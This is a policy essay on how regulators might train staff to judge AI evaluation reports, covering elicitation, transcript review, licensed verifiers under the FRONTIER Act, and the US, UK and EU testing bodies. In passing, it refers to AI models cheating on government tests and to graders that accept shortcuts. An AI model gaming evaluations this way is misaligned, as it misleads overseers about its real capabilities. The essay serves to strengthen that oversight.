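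The basketball study does not fit the explanation neatly. Coaches and journalists had been getting prompt, clear feedback for years, because they see the result of each shot about a second after it leaves the player's hands. They still did no better than novices. One possible reason is that spectators seldom have to commit to a prediction before the ball arrives, whereas players have to decide where to run. If so, telling officials afterward which reports were misleading may teach them little unless they first write down what they think is wrong with each one.

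### A trial that could settle the matter

None of these studies tested people who review AI evaluations. Researchers could do this by training beginners in different ways and seeing who finds the flaws in a set of reports. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a similar trial in medical education, in which doctors in training reviewed five published papers, each with ten deliberate errors added.

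The organizers would run some evaluations properly and keep the results. They would then rerun half of them with a known flaw, such as a smaller token budget, partly hidden instructions or a grader that accepts a shortcut, and write up the new scores as a developer unaware of the flaw would. This might give 20 test reports, ten sound and ten flawed.

The participants would be people with some technical training who had never run an evaluation. The organizers would assign them at random to one of three groups for a month:

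1. One group would run evaluations, change the setup and see how the scores changed.
2. Another would study transcripts in which experienced evaluators had marked and explained the faults.
3. The last would read reports and say what they thought was wrong with each.

All three groups should spend the same number of hours. The people reading reports should also learn the right answer after each one, because otherwise they might do poorly for lack of feedback rather than lack of practice. Some of them could go without the answers, to show how much feedback helps.

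Everyone would then judge the same 20 reports. Reviewers would have to say what a flaw was to get credit for it, since someone who doubted every report would otherwise score ten out of ten. The organizers would also count false alarms. A reviewer who identified eight of the flawed reports but condemned six of the sound ones would be less useful to most regulators than one who identified five and condemned one. Reviewers should also state how confident they are, which would show whether any kind of training made them overconfident.

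The trial need not be very large. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the number of major errors *BMJ* reviewers found in the first test paper, out of nine, had a standard deviation of 1.9, or about 21 percentage points. If reviewers of AI reports varied as much, a trial with about 31 people in each of two groups would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 70 people in each group.

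Several additions would make the result more informative. Some of the flaws should be kinds that no group saw in training, since worked examples may help only with familiar ones. After judging the reports, participants could see the transcripts and judge again, which would show whether their errors came from poor reading or from missing information. The organizers could repeat the test with new reports after six months, the point at which the benefit of the *BMJ* training had disappeared. They could also give the reports to experienced evaluators and compare their results with those of each group of beginners.

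If the people who studied transcripts found as many flaws as those who ran evaluations, with no more false alarms, a beginner would not need to run tests to learn the early part of the skill. If they also matched the experienced evaluators, the strong claim would be false. If those who ran evaluations did clearly better, especially on unfamiliar flaws, that would support the claim that judgment comes mainly from testing. It would not prove that judgment comes only from testing, because a month is short compared with the years Collins spent among physicists. The organizers can plant only flaws they have thought of, so the trial could not measure how well anyone finds other flaws.

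## Ways to gain or replace hands-on experience

Until somebody runs such a trial, a public body has to train its reviewers without knowing which training works best. It can give them written procedures, let them do part of an evaluator's job, pay other people to do the testing, or have AI agents run the tests. The options differ mainly in how often reviewers change a setup themselves, see the effect on the score, and discover that they were wrong.

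### Written procedure

The cheapest option is to give reviewers rules that experienced evaluators have written down. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST, which houses CAISI, published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2. It draws on CAISI's experience testing leading models with American developers, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NAAIMES, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, followed in July with *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators that builds on NIST's draft.

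NAAIMES turned much of the craft into instructions, but most of them still require someone to decide how much is enough.

| Part of the work | Instruction | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Tune on one set of tasks and report the score on another. Record each change, the reason for it and its effect. | Which changes to try, and when to stop |
| Grading | Check an AI grader against human judgments on a representative sample. | How much disagreement to accept |
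| First runs | Start with small runs to find bugs, and alternate them with larger ones. | When the setup is ready for the full run |
| Model provider | Compare early results with published scores and investigate substantial differences. | How large a difference is substantial |
| Transcripts | Read failed and odd attempts, and sort the failures into categories. | What counts as odd |

Even a numerical rule can mislead a beginner. NAAIMES suggests keeping 2 to 5 tasks for exploring by hand, 70 to 80 percent for tuning the setup and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. A developer with forty hacking challenges might therefore explore with 3, tune on 28 and report a score on the other 9. Tuning wouldn't have inflated that score, but each challenge would be worth 11 percentage points, which would make it almost useless. A footnote says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number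 of tasks usually matters more. Someone who had seen scores vary widely between runs would probably notice the problem without the footnote, but so would a statistician who had never tested a model.

The guide also doesn't cover the official's main task, because NAAIMES left out how to interpret results. It also left out tests of AI agents, such as a test in which a model uses a command line to break into computers. NAAIMES said only that many of the same practices apply to agents, and that scaffolds, agents' reliability and the isolated environments they run in need more specialized guidance. The guide also excludes studies of how much a model helps people do something, and attempts to break through a model's safeguards.

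NIST's draft covers agents as well as language models, and one of its three parts is about analyzing and reporting results. Its main readers are the technical staff who run evaluations, but NIST also asked for comments from people who only use the reports, such as procurement specialists. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on how reliably agents perform. NAAIMES was still citing the draft in July.

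Both guides cover only automated evaluations, where a program or an AI model does the grading. NAAIMES warns that automated grading can push evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score rather than what they want to know. A reviewer who learned to judge evaluations only from these guides might not think to ask whether a developer had made that mistake.

Regulators may find the guides most useful as a list of records to demand. NAAIMES tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final setup, and to keep full logs of what the model and the grader did. An official who asked for these records would learn much of what Collins wanted physicists to report about the difficulty of their experiments. The official would also learn more than *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires, since a list of the techniques a developer used doesn't show how close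 the developer came to choosing something better.

Reading a guide does not give anyone practice. Even UK AISI supplements its elicitation protocol with a working group, which a regulator with no evaluators on staff does not have.

### Practice on public models

Reviewers can start practicing without any developer's cooperation by running a public benchmark on a publicly available model and checking whether they get the published score. NIST thinks automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, and NAAIMES expects them to be among the first tests that new evaluators run.

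Reproducing a published score is one of the few exercises in which a beginner quickly learns that something is wrong. If the published score is 70 percent and she gets 45, she has to find out whether the prompt, the grader or the provider caused the gap. The exercise requires little more than her time and a modest fee for using the model. Whittlestone and Clark had roughly this kind of testing in mind.

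Reproducing a published score teaches a reviewer to match a known answer, but judging a new model is hard because nobody knows the answer. The published score may also be wrong. A reviewer who reproduced the usual SWE-bench Verified scores in 2025 would also have reproduced the effects of the benchmark's faulty tests.

### Rerunning part of a developer's test

A regulator with access to the new model could rerun some of the developer's own tasks. Suppose cut-off instructions had spoiled eight of the forty hacking challenges. A random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 92 percent of the time. If they had spoiled only one challenge, the chance would fall to 25 percent.

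If a task's instructions were cut off in the developer's run, they will be cut off again when reviewers rerun it with the same prompts and scaffold. The two scores will agree, and the reviewers will miss the fault. An exact rerun therefore mostly checks whether the developer reported its results honestly. To learn whether the elicitation was weak, reviewers have to change something, such as the scaffold or the token budget, and making these changes also gives them hands-on practice.

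The computing can be cheap. UK AISI paid roughly $10 per attempt for its 50-million-token hacking runs. At that rate, trying ten challenges five times each with three different setups would cost about $1,500. Staff time costs much more, and the regulator also needs secure computers and either the developer's permission or a law that makes permission unnecessary.

Reviewers who start from a working setup will not learn how to build one. They will also practice only on tests that the developer chose to run, so they may get good at raising a model's score on a hacking test without noticing that nobody tested the model on biology.

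### Reading raw transcripts

A regulator that cannot run the model can ask for transcripts, though reading them takes a long time. If a model attempts 40 challenges ten times each, a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each transcript will need 100 hours.

AI scanners like CAISI's save work, but people who read only the flagged transcripts get no practice in deciding for themselves what looks wrong. A regulator could train its staff by having them read a random batch of transcripts before they see what the scanner flagged.

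Reviewers may learn more from transcripts of earlier runs than from those of the final test, which most would ask for. NAAIMES tells evaluators to label each run as debugging, development or final testing, and to record what they changed between runs. A reviewer could read the failures from one development run, write down which change she would make and how much she expects it to help, and then look at the next run. This would take her through much of the elicitation loop without running the model herself, and she could repeat it many times in a week.

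She would still see only the changes that the developer tried. If she thought the model needed a different scaffold, she would not learn whether she was right. Developers may also be reluctant to share early runs because these can reveal how they build their products.

### Joint testing, hiring and secondment

Institutes can learn from one another by testing the same model. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published the results in November 2024. That month the international network also reported on its first joint exercise, in which several members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results.

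Such differences make joint testing good training. If a team scores ten points below its partner, it knows that at least one of them has made a mistake, and it has experienced colleagues to help find it. Something similar happened when Checkhov worked beside the Glasgow physicists.

But every partner needs access to the model, permission to share sensitive tasks, and staff who can run tests. A regulator without testers could at most send people to watch. Partners may also make the same mistakes. UK AISI developed Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations, which NAAIMES recommends. CAISI uses Inspect too, so a bug in it could give both institutes the same wrong score.

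A regulator can gain experience fastest by hiring people who already have it. The weapons laboratories' history suggests that such people can also train colleagues who have never run a test, if they stay long enough. Experienced people are expensive because AI companies want to hire them too, and their knowledge goes out of date. Collins's knowledge of detectors did so over ten years, and an evaluator who stops testing might fall behind in a year or two.

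Secondment, in which staff work temporarily for another organization, keeps knowledge fresher. A regulator with ten reviewers could send two at a time to a testing institute for six months. Everyone would have had a turn after two and a half years, with a fifth of the team away at any time. By then the first pair would have been back for two years and might need to go again.

The regulator could also borrow staff from developers, who know most about getting good performance from their own models. But those staff would be reviewing their employer or its competitors, and would probably expect to return to their old jobs. An evaluator on loan from a testing institute or a non-profit would have less of a conflict of interest, though perhaps less knowledge of the newest models.

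### Leaving the testing to licensed verifiers

Governments often let others collect audit evidence. Stein and colleagues compared who does what in nine American auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the computer security of nuclear plants. In aviation, public bodies play a large part in designing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security information, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

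Stein and colleagues found that public bodies did more where the information was sensitive, the rules were costly to check, the risks were uncertain and an accident could badly harm outsiders. They expect the most safety-critical AI evaluations to meet these conditions, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, and recommend that public bodies take part in them directly. They think private firms under public oversight may be more efficient at auditing a company's governance and security, and at testing a model as a customer would use it.

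The comparison of the nine regimes does not measure how well any of them worked. It assumes that a regime is effective when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. It therefore shows where the American government has kept the judging for itself, but not whether aircraft are safer as a result or whether officials who only judge auditors judge them badly.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would bring AI closer to the arrangement for radio devices. It would require developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would report to the government at least every six months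 on whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low.

Under the bill, a verifier reviews the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and response to risks. The bill's definition of an assessment does not mention running tests. The verifier would have enough access to test models, but later regulations would set the minimum requirements for an assessment. If those regulations allowed it, a verifier paid by the government could do the job largely by reviewing documents.

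Verifiers may also lack experience. Applicants for a license would have to describe their methods and their staff's technical qualifications, and show that they are independent of the AI industry. But many of the people with the most practice at elicitation work or have worked in that industry. A strict independence rule would make it harder to find skilled staff, and a loose one would let staff check the work of their former colleagues. Verifiers could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who would have to meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest.

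### Whether the overseers would still need practice

Under the *FRONTIER Act*, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would oversee the verifiers. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that "every element of the applicant's plan is adequate", including its choice of benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a license if technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete. These decisions require much the same judgment as reading a developer's report. For example, judging whether a plan to use two scaffolds and a 5-million-token budget is adequate requires being able to tell whether that is a serious effort.

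Panels of experts would advise on licenses, so the Under Secretary's staff could rely on them for some of this judgment, though they would have less time to do so in an emergency. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model, but the developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. At that hearing, officials would have to defend a technical finding against the company that knows the model best.

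The overseers would also get little feedback from ordinary work. A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, but a government cannot wait for catastrophes to learn which verifiers are good. The bill offers a better way to learn, because the Under Secretary could at any time order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. If a different verifier did the work, and officials wrote down beforehand what they expected it to find, they would learn something each time about the verifiers and their own judgment.

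So the overseers probably wouldn't need to run tests every week, but at least some of them would need to practice judging methods and have their mistakes corrected. The bill does not specify how they would get that practice. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the market for verifiers and on their independence, but the sponsors' summary of that report does not mention the verifiers' skill.

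Congress has not passed the bill. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees that day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no later action as of early September. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models and hoped a committee would take up the bill in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

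OpenAI supports the proposal for independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month, Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). After the November elections, Smith thought a federal standard and tougher oversight had become possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

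### AI agents that run the tests

A regulator might not need many human testers if AI agents could do the work. NAAIMES already lets evaluators use an AI model to improve their prompts, and an agent could also read the failures, repair the tools and rerun the test overnight. This would make a second test much cheaper, but nobody at the regulator would have worked through the elicitation loop themselves.

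Agents do not yet make the same judgments as people. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, for example, engineers judged more tasks broken than the supervised agents did. When the two disagree, someone who has learned to make these judgments has to decide which verdict to believe.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how AI help affects learning. They recruited 52 people who programmed regularly in Python but did not know Trio, a library for making a program handle several jobs at once. All of them had to complete short tasks with Trio, and half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

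People with the assistant scored 50 percent on average, and people without it scored 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. People without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which may be how they learned. The assistant also did not make people significantly faster on average.

Quiz results seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who had it do the whole job did badly, while those who asked it for explanations or asked it only conceptual questions did about as well as people who had worked without it. These groups were small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have been more curious.

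Debugging is the part of programming most like diagnosing a failed evaluation, so the result should worry a regulator that plans to automate its tests. A supervisor who receives a corrected score of 54 percent and a note that the agent repaired three prompts has not had to wonder why the model failed. But the trial covered a single session with a chat assistant, so it cannot show what people learn from supervising agents for a year, when they might see hundreds of evaluations instead of the handful they could run by hand.

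A supervisor might learn a good deal from that many cases if she made her own diagnosis before seeing what the agent had changed. She could also run one evaluation in twenty entirely by hand. This would help her notice when the agent was wrong, which she could not learn to do from the agent's own summaries. But it would slow the work, and managers under pressure to clear a backlog would be tempted to drop it.

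### Who tests models for governments

The British, American and European bodies have taken different routes. UK AISI tests models itself, using access that developers have agreed to give, and has published much of what it has learned about elicitation and cheating. Its budget is about eight times that of CAISI, the American body, which gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

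Stein and colleagues estimated, very roughly, that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. If CAISSI employed 200 people, it would have $50,000 a year per person for pay, computing and everything else. With the same number of staff, UK AISI would have $400,000 per person.

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with safety testing. Under the EU's code of practice for these models, developers' evaluations must be reproducible, and the results must hold up within the test and outside it. Contractors can supply the AI Office with tests, but its staff will gain practice only if they work alongside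 the contractors instead of just reading reports from them and from developers.

CAISI has tested models for years but may be losing the people who know how to do it. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also serves as acting director. Other staff have left too, and the center has stopped publishing its research, which members of Congress began to question in August. The halt in publishing also affects other governments, since their evaluators learned from CAISI's account of how models cheated on its tests.

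The Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. By November, CAISSI officials had been reporting informally to the White House, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear political pressure could alter or mute the center's findings, while others hope being closer to the president will bring it more money.

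CAISSI's access to models is also less certain than it seemed in the spring. On May 6 NIST announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate new models before release, but it later took the announcement down, as CIO Dive reported. A month later President Trump chose a different agency to lead the testing of models' hacking abilities.

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires several agencies to build a classified process for measuring those abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a mandatory license.

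Thirty days is long enough for one round of thorough testing, but it leaves little time to fix a weak test setup and start again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the arrangement concerns the use of AI in offensive and defensive cyber operations, so it gives nobody practice at testing whether models can help with biological weapons.

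NSA staff may become very good at testing AI models for hacking ability, but few outsiders will be able to learn from them or correct them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. It proposes bringing in government-funded research centers that take no money from AI developers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have technical staff and secure buildings, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, but it would give the government a second group of experienced testers who could point out the NSA's mistakes.

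The administration has mostly relied on the companies to address dangers other than hacking. On September 29 the heads of leading AI developers signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump, who asked them for "tremendous self-policing". By early November his administration had not said how it would check whether they were complying.
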